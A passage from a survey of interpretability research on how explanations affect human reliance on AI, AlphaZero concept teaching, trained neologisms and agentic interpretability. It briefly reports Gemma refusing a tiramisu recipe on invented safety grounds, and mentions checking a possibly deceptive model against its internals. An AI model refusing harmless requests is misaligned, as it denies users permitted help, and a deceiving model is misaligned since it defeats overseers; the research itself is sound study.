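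A more serious objection is that better models may need less from their users. More medical knowledge cannot replace a symptom that the patient never mentioned, but a model could ask about it, as doctors routinely do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history agreed with the final one in 66 cases. A test that gives the model a finished description of the case does not show whether it would ask the right questions. If future models do ask them, the first drop in the Oxford table may largely disappear, but only a test with people who leave things out can confirm this.

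Stronger models also make complementary performance harder to achieve. If an AI is right on 98 scans out of 100, a doctor can correct at most two of its answers and could wrongly overrule any of the other 98. For some tasks, it may then be best to let the AI work alone. Where the law or the stakes require a person to check its answers, researchers still have to measure how often that person catches an error. Since 1,000 scans would contain only about 20 errors, researchers would probably need to plant more, but people who see errors more often may also watch for them more closely.

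## What explanations do to people's decisions

Explanations often make people more willing to accept an AI's answer without making them better at judging it, though some kinds do help people catch errors. Developers often add explanations so that someone checking the answers, such as a doctor, can tell the wrong ones from the right ones. They assume that a wrong answer will come with visibly bad reasons, but experiments have found little support for this.

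### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, distinguishes three levels at which researchers can evaluate an explanation method.

- *Application-grounded evaluation* puts real users to work on their real task. To test a diagnostic system in this way, in the example given by *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), doctors would make diagnoses with its help, and researchers would compare their performance with a reasonable baseline.
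- *Human-grounded evaluation* gives people a simplified task. *Explain To Decide* (2023) lists three such tasks: choosing the better of two explanations, predicting what the model will do (forward simulation), and working out what would change its output (counterfactual simulation).
- *Functionally grounded evaluation* involves no people. Researchers pick a formal property as a proxy for a good explanation, such as the size of a decision tree, and measure that.

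The randomisation tests of saliency maps belong to the third level, and the study in which people rated a dog-breed classifier belongs to the second. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend proxies mainly for kinds of model that tests with people have already validated. They also suggested building a large table of how well each explanation method performs on each real task. According to *Explanation from Specification* (2020), they hoped that a few underlying properties, such as the users' expertise, would explain the pattern of results. Such a table could supply the kind of principle Kim later asked for, because a designer could use it to predict how an untested method would perform.

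Asking people which explanations they prefer can mislead researchers about which ones improve decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work by Buçinca and co-workers in which people preferred one kind of explanation but made better decisions with another.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers use cases with known answers and report the results separately for the cases that the AI got right and those that it got wrong. If the AI is right in a share p of the cases, then

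accuracy = p · R + (1 − p) · W

where R is the share of correct final decisions when the AI is right, and W is the share when it is wrong. Suppose that an AI is right 84% of the time, and that adding an explanation raises R from 95% to 97% and lowers W from 60% to 50%. Accuracy hardly moves, from 89.4% to 89.5%. A study that reported only accuracy would conclude that the explanation did nothing, although people now miss half of the AI's errors instead of 40%.

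When the answer is a number, such as a price, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is a person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the person's final estimate. Someone who first says $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A high weight shows that the person relied on the model, but whether that was appropriate depends on whether the model was right.

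### Seeing inside a simple model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

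The researchers varied whether the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and whether participants saw its coefficients or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features listed. The two-feature and eight-feature versions made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in people's behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

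In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw inside the two-feature model were better at guessing its predictions than the other groups, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. This model was the most interpretable by the standard of forward simulation.

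The advantage did not carry over to participants' decisions. People who were shown the internals of the two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model as a black box. The experiment was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. On ordinary apartments the model had a smaller average error than the participants, so following it more closely would have reduced their error on average.

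The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large error. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. An apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms therefore gets a prediction $700,000 higher than a similar one with a single bathroom. People who could see the coefficients corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't. The table's last column shows this difference in standard deviations, calculated from the paper's test statistics.

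| Experiment | Participants | Design | Reduction in correction when people saw the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's prediction | 0.37 and 0.35 (two apartments) |
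| 4, with warning | 403 | As above, plus a notice that the apartment was unusual | 0.00 and 0.16 (neither significant) |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute these results to information overload. Someone busy reading coefficients may not notice that an apartment has more bathrooms than bedrooms. The harm disappeared in the third experiment, where people had already looked at each apartment by itself. It disappeared or shrank in the fourth, where a red notice pointed out the odd layout.

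Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen or said, could also have contributed to the first two results. People who could simulate the model well had just written down its inflated price as their guess. But the effect still appeared in the fourth experiment, which dropped that question, so it can occur without people anchoring on their own guess. The evidence for overload is indirect, because the notice may have helped simply by telling people what to look for. The effects are also modest and come from one linear model and participants who were not estate agents.

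The researchers could design the misleading apartments because they had read the model's coefficients and seen that it overvalued bathrooms. Access to the model's internals helped them find its faults in advance, but it hindered people who were using the model to make one decision after another. The paper suggests hiding the internals until the user asks for them, warning users about unusual cases, and having them make their own estimate first. The experiments support the last two suggestions but did not test the first.

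### Explanations as persuasion

A linear model's coefficients are the same for every apartment, but most explanation methods give reasons for a particular answer. Bansal and colleagues tested whether such reasons help people decide when to accept an answer. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks. In two of them, participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, using 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews. In the third, they answered 20 reasoning questions of the kind used in the LSAT, the US law school admission test. After screening, each condition had about 100 participants.

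The researchers chose the items so that the AI was about as accurate as people. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions, while people in pilot studies scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT. This left room for complementary performance, which earlier studies of explanations had mostly ruled out by using an AI far better than its users.

Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the AI's answer for reviews, and was a short written argument for the LSAT. Participants learned after every item whether they had been right. On the reviews, they earned a bonus only if they did better than the AI would have alone.

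People who saw the AI's answer and confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. People who also saw an explanation of the answer judged 88% correctly, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations had no significant benefit in the other two tasks either.

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations of the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, a difference not visible in the averages. On book reviews, they raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. The paper's summary, that explanations made people accept advice whether or not it was correct, therefore fits only two of the three tasks. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, so participants learned to trust it less. In a sample of written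 comments, 30% of the people judging book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those answering LSAT questions.

Persuasion would explain the results on the other two tasks. A method that looks for words in favour of "positive" will find some in most reviews, including many negative ones. A reader who sees praise highlighted in the first sentence may stop before reaching the complaint at the end. On the reviews, the researchers also tested explanations in which a person had picked out the most convincing phrase. Participants rated these as more useful than the automatic ones (53% against 38% on beer reviews) but were no more accurate with them.

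As a remedy, the researchers tried an adaptive explanation, which also highlighted the evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was below its median. People then agreed with the AI less often in the doubtful cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Accuracy is hard to improve this way because the AI was right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews in each task and wrong on only 7. Someone who overruled it on all 25 would be wrong more often than someone who always agreed, so a warning helps only people who can then work out the answer themselves.

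### Advice that comes with a goal

The cooking game that Kim described in her keynote led to a more encouraging result. In *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022), Das, Kim and Chernova studied novices who received advice on what to do next. The advice was sometimes wrong, and sometimes it stopped after players had got used to it. Some players saw only the recommended action, while others also saw the subgoal it was meant to serve. The players who saw subgoals performed better, were better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, and coped better when the advice stopped.

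If the system states its goal, the player can check the advice against it. Suppose the system recommends slicing mushrooms. A novice can't tell from this alone whether the advice is a mistake. If the system adds that the mushrooms are for the pancakes, the player may notice that the action doesn't fit the goal, and can still make pancakes without further instructions. Highlighted words in a review don't allow a comparable check, because the method selects them for supporting the answer.

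This interpretation also suggests when explaining an action by its goal would not help. The player must know enough to see that the action does not serve the goal. Most people know what goes into pancakes, but a patient who learns that a drug is "to lower blood pressure" cannot check the dose. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal could also mislead people, since every step would fit that goal.

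### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

People also have to find checking worth the effort. As a rough model, checking an answer pays when

c < (1 − p) · q · g

where c is the cost of the check in time and effort, p is the probability that the AI is right, q is the chance that the check leads to a correct answer when the AI is wrong, and g is what the person gains by being right instead of wrong. In the beer task, a correct answer earned 5 cents and the AI was right 84% of the time. Apart from the bonuses, even a perfect check was worth only 0.16 × 5 = 0.8 cents per review.

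An explanation can make checking worthwhile by lowering c or raising q. Highlighted words do little of either, because the reader still has to read the rest of the review to see whether it contradicts them. Few participants tried to use explanations for checking. In the comments that Bansal and colleagues analysed, 17 people described using them to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 used them to skim the text faster. Checking was especially rare on the LSAT, where following an argument about a logic question can take as much work as answering the question.

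Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). In five studies, 731 participants tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The researchers varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment for success, and all three affected how often people accepted wrong answers. Explanations could reduce this error when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation was easy to check. A maze is an ideal case, though, because finding a route takes a long search but anyone can see whether a proposed route runs through a wall. Few medical or legal questions have answers that people can check so easily.

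*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, reports results consistent with the same idea. In the experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. When the model explained its answers, people relied on them more, whether the answers were correct or incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A source gives the reader something outside the answer to check it against, and a contradiction can reveal a problem without further research. However, the study did not vary how much effort checking took, so it supports the account less directly than the mazes do.

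Professionals do much of their checking outside the program. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) reports interviews with nine doctors and five teachers about imagined AI systems for choosing drug doses or placing students in courses. The participants described 60 actions they would take based on 12 kinds of information. For example, they would open a patient's record, call a pharmacist or speak to a student's other teachers. An explanation that tells a doctor which fact to confirm with the pharmacist could make that check quicker. But one doctor, asked what they would do with a list of the variables the model had used, said they would probably trust the system more. Given Bansal's results, that response is worrying. The interviews show what professionals expect to do with an explanation, which may differ from what they would do on a busy ward.

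### Showing people a model's internals

Most of this evidence concerns explanations that score or describe the inputs to a model. Much less is known about how people use tools that reveal activations, features or circuits. Researchers built most of these tools for one another, and using them often requires programming. Experiments with specialist auditors provide some evidence of the tools' value, but they do not show what the tools do for ordinary users.

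*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that lets people without a background in AI examine models with up to 405 billion parameters. The tool displays a grid with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the highest-scoring token according to the logit lens, which applies the model's final token-scoring matrix directly to that layer's activations. The Jacobian lens, by contrast, first estimates the activations' average effect on the final layer. The token shown is roughly what the model would output if it stopped at that layer, but it may play no part in the model's answer.

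The user can test whether an activation matters by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid to another's, which performs activation patching. In one demonstration, Llama 3.1 70B completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When the user replaces a middle-layer activation at the end of "Colosseum" with one from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the model answers "Paris". As with causal tracing, this does not show that the model stores the location only there, though users could easily conclude that from one striking result.

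The researchers compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of the architecture of GPT-2, a smaller language model. They recruited 61 people without formal AI training for a session of about an hour, and randomly assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer. Afterwards, participants answered 13 questions on how language models produce text.

PatchLens users answered 7.44 questions correctly on average and Transformer Explainer users 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. The study therefore does not show which tool taught more, but a sizeable advantage for PatchLens is unlikely. The study could reliably detect only a difference of at least 2.2 questions. The Transformer Explainer group also started with more interest in learning about AI, which may have helped them.

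The groups differed more clearly in what they did with the tools. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 others. Lincroft and colleagues regard this as evidence that people can learn what to ask from a tool, and many of the prompts did adapt questions from the tutorial. But PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example already running. Each unit of the PatchLens tutorial also suggests that learners try a prompt of their own. The difference may therefore reflect the instructions more than the value of seeing inside a model.

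PatchLens users also reported slightly less mental effort, with a median of 7 out of 10 against 8 for the other group. They rated their own understanding about as highly as the other group did, although they answered fewer questions correctly. Their self-ratings were higher than their scores on six of the nine topics tested, compared with one topic for the other group. This is only weak evidence of overconfidence, because there were so few people and only one or two questions on most topics. The pattern resembles the findings on explanations of single answers, which people found useful even when they did not make better decisions.

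Participants in the study did not judge whether a model's answers were right, so it provides no evidence about reliance. Lincroft and colleagues cite three studies of how people used language models after being taught about them, and the results seem to conflict. Puppart and Aru found in 2025 that a short lesson on how a model works and where it fails did not stop people from adopting its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore right ones more often. Clerc and co-workers found in 2026 that a two-hour workshop improved students' ability to judge a model's responses. Vu and co-workers found that inoculation, which warns people about misleading content in advance, led them to verify more. The lessons differed in length and content, so the results may not actually conflict. None of the three studies used a tool that shows a model's internals.

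### A protocol for testing such tools

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability, propose a way to fill this gap. Their evaluation protocol has five dimensions. Four concern the explanation and the model: whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether it stays the same across random seeds and settings, and whether the components it names really cause the behaviour. The fifth concerns people, and has two main measures:

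explanation utility = P(correct prediction | explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

debugging utility = P(error fixed | explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation)

Researchers can test an explanation by asking participants to predict what the model will do on new inputs, or to find the cause of an error and propose a repair. If 60% of participants fix an error without an explanation and 75% fix it with one, the debugging utility is 0.15. Researchers should also check whether different people interpret the same explanation the same way.

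The paper recommends that researchers report results on all five dimensions, including unfavourable ones. It acknowledges that studies with people are slow and expensive, and that an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to a doctor, or the reverse. The protocol is a proposal, and its value depends on whether good scores predict better work in practice.

The apartment experiments give a reason to doubt that high explanation utility means better decisions. People who saw inside the two-feature model predicted its outputs far better than anyone else, so the model would have scored very well, but they were worse at correcting it when it made a large mistake. Researchers could detect this by separately scoring the inputs on which the model fails, as studies of reliance do. Debugging utility is closer to what users need, but it assumes that they already know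 something is wrong. Researchers could also test a convincing explanation taken from a different model or a random network as a control. If people do equally well with it, the benefit cannot have come from what the original explanation revealed about the model.

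## Teaching people concepts that only the machine has

AlphaZero acquired many human chess concepts by playing against itself. Kim's drawing of two circles also has a region for concepts that machines have and people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev, Kim and colleagues searched for such concepts and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players.

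### Finding a concept without knowing what it is

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. Their method, like TCAV, assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. TCAV needs someone to supply examples of the concept, which is impossible when nobody knows the concept, so they used AlphaZero's choices instead.

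From any position, AlphaZero's search explores a tree of possible continuations and prefers one line of play to the others. If a concept motivates the preferred plan, it should be more strongly present along that line than along a rejected one. Let z_t⁺ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z_t⁻ the activations at the same point in a rejected line. The method looks for the vector v that

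minimises Σ_i |v_i|, subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every t up to T

where T is the length of the line. Minimising the sum pushes most entries of v to zero, which keeps out irrelevant information. Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the researchers reverse the inequality. The problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution without getting stuck on a worse one. A vector of zeros also satisfies these inequalities, so the calculation needs some extra condition, such as a minimum gap between the two sides.

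In an invented example with two activations and a minimum gap of 1, the preferred line exceeds the rejected one by (2, 3) in one comparison and by (2, −1) in another. Only the first activation is higher in both preferred lines. The smallest vector that meets the minimum gap in both comparisons is (0.5, 0), which gives the second activation no weight.

Two lines of play can differ in many ways, so many vectors can fit a single comparison. The researchers therefore compared each preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different moves. They ignored pairs that AlphaZero rated almost equally, since its choice between the two lines may have been arbitrary.

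To decide which layers to search, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. They measured the rank of each set of activations, meaning the number of independent directions it covers. AlphaZero's games covered more directions in two late layers, including one that helps choose moves. The positions themselves had a lower rank in AlphaZero's games than in human ones, so a greater variety of positions does not explain the difference.

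### Choosing what to teach

A vector found in this way may be useless or already familiar to people, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters.

They first tested each vector for teachability. They collected prototypes, which are positions whose best continuation satisfies all the inequalities, and showed some of them to another AI agent that did not know the concept. Then they checked whether the agent got better at playing similar positions. Prototypes of a random vector would not help the agent.

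The second filter, for novelty, kept a vector only if it contained information present in the activations from AlphaZero's games and absent from those of human games. For example, if activations from human games varied along only two of three dimensions, and activations from AlphaZero's games varied along all three, a vector along the third dimension would pass.

This filter compares games, which are an incomplete record of what people know. Grandmasters may understand an idea that rarely appears in their games because their opponents know how to avoid it, and the filter would count that idea as new.

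Some independent evidence suggests that strong chess programs depart from human concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65%. The deeper layers may use concepts of their own, or they may have merged the human ones with other information, as AlphaZero's later layers seem to do with material.

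The researchers turned the concepts that passed both filters into chess puzzles. In one, White's queen and rooks point at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

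### Four grandmasters

The four participants were current or former world champions in classical, blitz or women's chess. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. All four did better on the new puzzles, as Schut and colleagues reported in a 2023 preprint. In the published paper, they wrote more cautiously that the results "suggest an improvement".

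The players' comments indicated that they understood AlphaZero's plans. Most of the ideas combined familiar components in ways that break the usual principles of good play. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn habits about which ideas matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero is more flexible because it never learned those habits. If they are right, the machine's knowledge is largely about when to use ideas that people already have.

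Four players is a very small sample. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, there would still have been a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved. The size of each player's improvement adds information, but scores on a short set of puzzles are imprecise. For example, a hypothetical player who solved 5 out of 12 puzzles before and 8 out of 12 after would have improved by only 1.2 times the expected sampling error.

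The study also had no control group, which is a more serious problem because a larger sample would not fix it. Players may have scored higher on the later puzzles because those puzzles were easier or because they had got used to the format. They may also have learned a general lesson from AlphaZero's solutions, such as to distrust the obvious attacking move. That would raise their scores on puzzles about many concepts, even if they had learned none of those concepts.

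World champions are hard to recruit, but the same four could have served as their own controls. Two would study concept A and two concept B, and then all four would solve puzzles on both. If the teaching conveyed particular concepts, each player should improve more on puzzles about the concept they had studied.

The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero, not success in later games. Agreement is a reasonable substitute in chess, because AlphaZero plays better than any person and the players can examine its moves on a board. A doctor who learns to agree with a diagnostic system does not have the same assurance that agreeing more means diagnosing better.

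Despite these weaknesses, the study started with a network's activations and went on to measure the performance of human experts, which few other studies have attempted. It is promising evidence that people can learn from what researchers find inside a network, though it is unclear how much of the players' improvement came from the concepts themselves.

### The case for new words

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without anyone naming them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will generally need names. They propose neologisms, new words for concepts that existing words do not capture. Some would convey human concepts to machines, and others would convey machine concepts to people.

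They give several reasons for coining new words. An ordinary word can suggest that a machine's concept is more like the human one than it is. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single activation that tracked whether a review was positive. A new name would remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they have yet to discover. Words also combine with other words, so a user who had a name for the machine's idea of a good answer could ask for a short answer that is good in that sense. Finally, a word that people keep using has to be at a practical level of detail, between a full description of a circuit and a vague remark about overall behaviour.

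Hewitt and colleagues concede that people may be able to describe any new concept with the words they have, but expect many of these descriptions to be long and awkward. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe one every time, and could not form "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't support the stronger claim in the paper's title, that existing words cannot be enough.

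Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between human and machine concepts is more likely to widen once machines can do things that people can't. They are replying to other critics, who expect the gap to close by itself as models improve. They also concede that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. In their view, a useful new word has to name something just beyond what its users already know.

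### How to train a new word

A language model stores an embedding, a list of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary. When a token appears in the input, the model looks up its embedding and passes it to the first layer. To create a neologism, the researchers add one token w to the vocabulary with an embedding E_w, which starts as a copy of an ordinary word's embedding or as random numbers. They then collect prompts x that contain the new word, each with a chosen response y_c that shows the concept and a rejected response y_r that doesn't. Training solves

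min over E_w of the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

where the loss L is low when the model is likely to produce the chosen response and unlikely to produce the rejected one. The algorithm changes only E_w. All the other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the prompt doesn't contain the new word.

The position paper reports three small experiments with Gemma, an open model from Google. In the first, a new token replaced the word "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600–1000 words". Gemma had never kept to the length limits on the test questions, but it did so much more often with the new token.

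In the second, the researchers trained a word for diversity, using responses that differed from earlier responses to the same question. They tested it by having Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen target within 100 guesses. Random guessing has a 69% chance within ten. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

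Only the third experiment tried to capture one of the machine's own concepts, since length and diversity are human ones. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma wrote effusively when asked for an answer that was "extremely" good in this new sense, and refused to give a recipe for tiramisu on safety grounds when asked for one that was "extremely not" good. It gave the first kind of answer an average score of 3.8 and the second kind 3.2. The new word therefore captured something about Gemma's preferences, but the experiment did not compare it with the ordinary word "good" in the same sentences, so we can't tell whether a new word was needed.

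### Asking a model what the word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly on a newer Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. They trained seven words on 2,100 examples each and tested them on 100 new questions. They also asked the model to explain each word, which they call self-verbalisation. The training had included no definitions, so the model had to rely on the embedding's effect alone.

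A model can invent a definition, so the researchers checked each one by plug-in evaluation. They put the definition into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it changed the answers in the same way. The score is the share of the gap between ordinary answers and training examples that the prompt closes:

score = (result − ordinary) / (training examples − ordinary)

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. With the new word, answers fell to about two sentences, a score of 98%. The table gives the percentage scores for the new word, a long description and the best one-word synonym that the model offered.

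| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The new words worked well for everything except long answers. The descriptions also did well on average, though Gemma had help writing them. It answered 12 questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into a prompt.

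A description can score highly without being accurate. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, and perhaps to reply with a random word or a string of characters. It scored 127% because such replies are certainly wrong, but a person reading it would not learn that the word meant "incorrect". Plug-in evaluation tests only whether a description has the right effect on one measured property, so it can't detect what else the description changes.

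Many of the synonyms the model gave for a trained word may reflect the word its embedding started from. The embedding for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and the model's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The embedding for frequent use of "like" began as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". This second set of synonyms had almost no effect on the answers, so the model seems to have been describing the original word more than the trained one.

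Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been exposed to the new word, the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because the models treat it as a request for brevity and people don't. But an arbitrary word in the same odd sentence might also shorten answers, and this should be checked before accepting the claim. Among the other synonyms, "text" closed 60% of the gap and "record" closed none of it, so some other words with no obvious connection to brevity also shorten answers considerably.

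### Control without understanding

The main objection to neologisms as an interpretability tool, illustrated by the "lack" example, is that a word may reliably control a model while nobody understands what it means to the model. In another experiment, the researchers trained a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. This is close to a true machine concept, since Gemini's probabilities define it. When a prompt contained the word, 67% of Gemma's answers had the property, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The word worked better than the examples, but the result doesn't show what such answers have in common.

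A trained word's advantage over examples may also shrink with better models. Given ten examples of a concept in the prompt, the small Gemma model did far worse than with a trained word, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did quite well.

Finding out whether a new word helps people understand a concept would require testing people. Participants could see answers with and without the property, and half of them could also learn the word and the model's description of it. All of them would then sort new answers. If the half who learned the word sorted better, they would have learned something from it. Neither neologism paper includes such a test. The grandmaster study tested learning but used no new words.

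### Learning through conversation

A definition is the same for every reader, whereas a good teacher finds out what a pupil already knows. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models take the role of the teacher, with their own workings as the subject. The method they call agentic interpretability has three components:

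- *Proactive assistance.* The model offers explanations and suggests what to explore, even if the user hasn't asked.
- *Conversation over several turns.* The user can ask for clarification, and the model can try another approach.
- *Mutual mental models.* The model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and the user gradually builds up a picture of how the model behaves.

Inspective interpretability, by contrast, examines the model's internals with methods such as probes, SAEs and activation patching. An AI's mental model of a user can be as simple as remembering that the user has never heard of gravitational waves. Without one, the AI would have to guess what to explain, or explain everything at length.

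The teacher analogy draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's theory that people learn best from tasks slightly too hard to do alone but possible with guidance. In the paper's imagined chess lesson, a language-model version of AlphaZero detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It then introduces a named concept, sets suitable puzzles and answers the player's questions. The grandmasters, by contrast, had a fixed set of puzzles and no one to answer their questions. The proposal is plausible as a way to teach, but it comes from a position paper and its examples are hypothetical.

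The most ambitious of them is "open-model surgery", in which researchers would switch off or amplify parts of a model while it explained what had changed. Neurosurgeons sometimes do something similar, keeping patients awake and talking during an operation to learn which functions a piece of tissue supports. Kim and colleagues suggest that the method could help even with a deceptive model, because the model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers can see inside it.

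Conversation also has drawbacks. It covers only what comes up, so it may miss an important behaviour, whereas a researcher who maps a circuit tries to cover every case. It also leaves no fixed object, such as a saliency map, that others can examine and dispute. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting. A model that adapts to its picture of the user may also change its behaviour in ways nobody intended.

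### When the person is part of the method

Testing such a conversation is difficult because the person's replies determine what the model says next. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Two people who start with the same question may have quite different conversations. The same person can't repeat the first conversation either, because they have already learned from it. Researchers therefore can't improve the method on a fixed set of test cases, as they can with an attribution method.

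The paper proposes measuring what people can do after the conversation. If the aim is to learn a machine concept, the person predicts f(x, y), the model's evaluation of a response y to an input x, such as whether it classifies the response as good. The score is the share of correct predictions on new cases. If nobody can query f directly, researchers can measure success at a task instead, such as a chess player's rating. If the aim is to improve the model, they can check whether changes suggested by the conversation improved its behavior. Other methods may produce the same improvement, so this would not show that anyone had understood the model.

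Despite this entanglement, researchers could still test whether people learn more from a conversation than from a written explanation that takes equally long to read. They could randomly assign people to one or the other and then give everyone the same test. The conversations would not need to be alike, because researchers would be comparing the two methods as a whole. They would need many participants, because people and conversations vary so much, and they would not learn which part of a conversation helped.

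Kim and colleagues also propose using language models in place of people during development, as a quick and cheap signal. The Oxford medical trial gives reason for caution, because its simulated patients did much better than real ones. A simulated pupil that already knows the material, or explains its confusion unusually clearly, would make a poor teacher look good.

### Can a model report on itself?

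A teacher has to know the subject, so agentic interpretability requires models to have some access to their own workings. Kim and colleagues admit that this access is doubtful. They write that models often can't explain why they do well on one task and badly on another, just as native speakers can rarely state the rules of their own grammar. They hope that the person and the model can work out the reasons together by trying examples and discussing the results.

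Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models have introspective access to their internal states. Lindsey requires a model's report about itself to meet four criteria. First, the report must be accurate. This is not enough on its own, because a model can correctly say that it is a transformer simply because it learned to say so in training. Second, the report must depend on the internal state, so that a different state would lead to a different report. Third, this dependence must be internal, which excludes a model that infers its state from its own earlier output. Fourth, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state, not just output the state's content.

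In the main experiment, he recorded a model's activations on a text in capital letters, subtracted those on a control text, and added the difference to the model's activations during another conversation. He had told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it did and connected the thought with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. He asked the yes-or-no question because an injected concept could make a model write "shouting" without any awareness of the concept, but would not by itself make the model report that it had noticed something.

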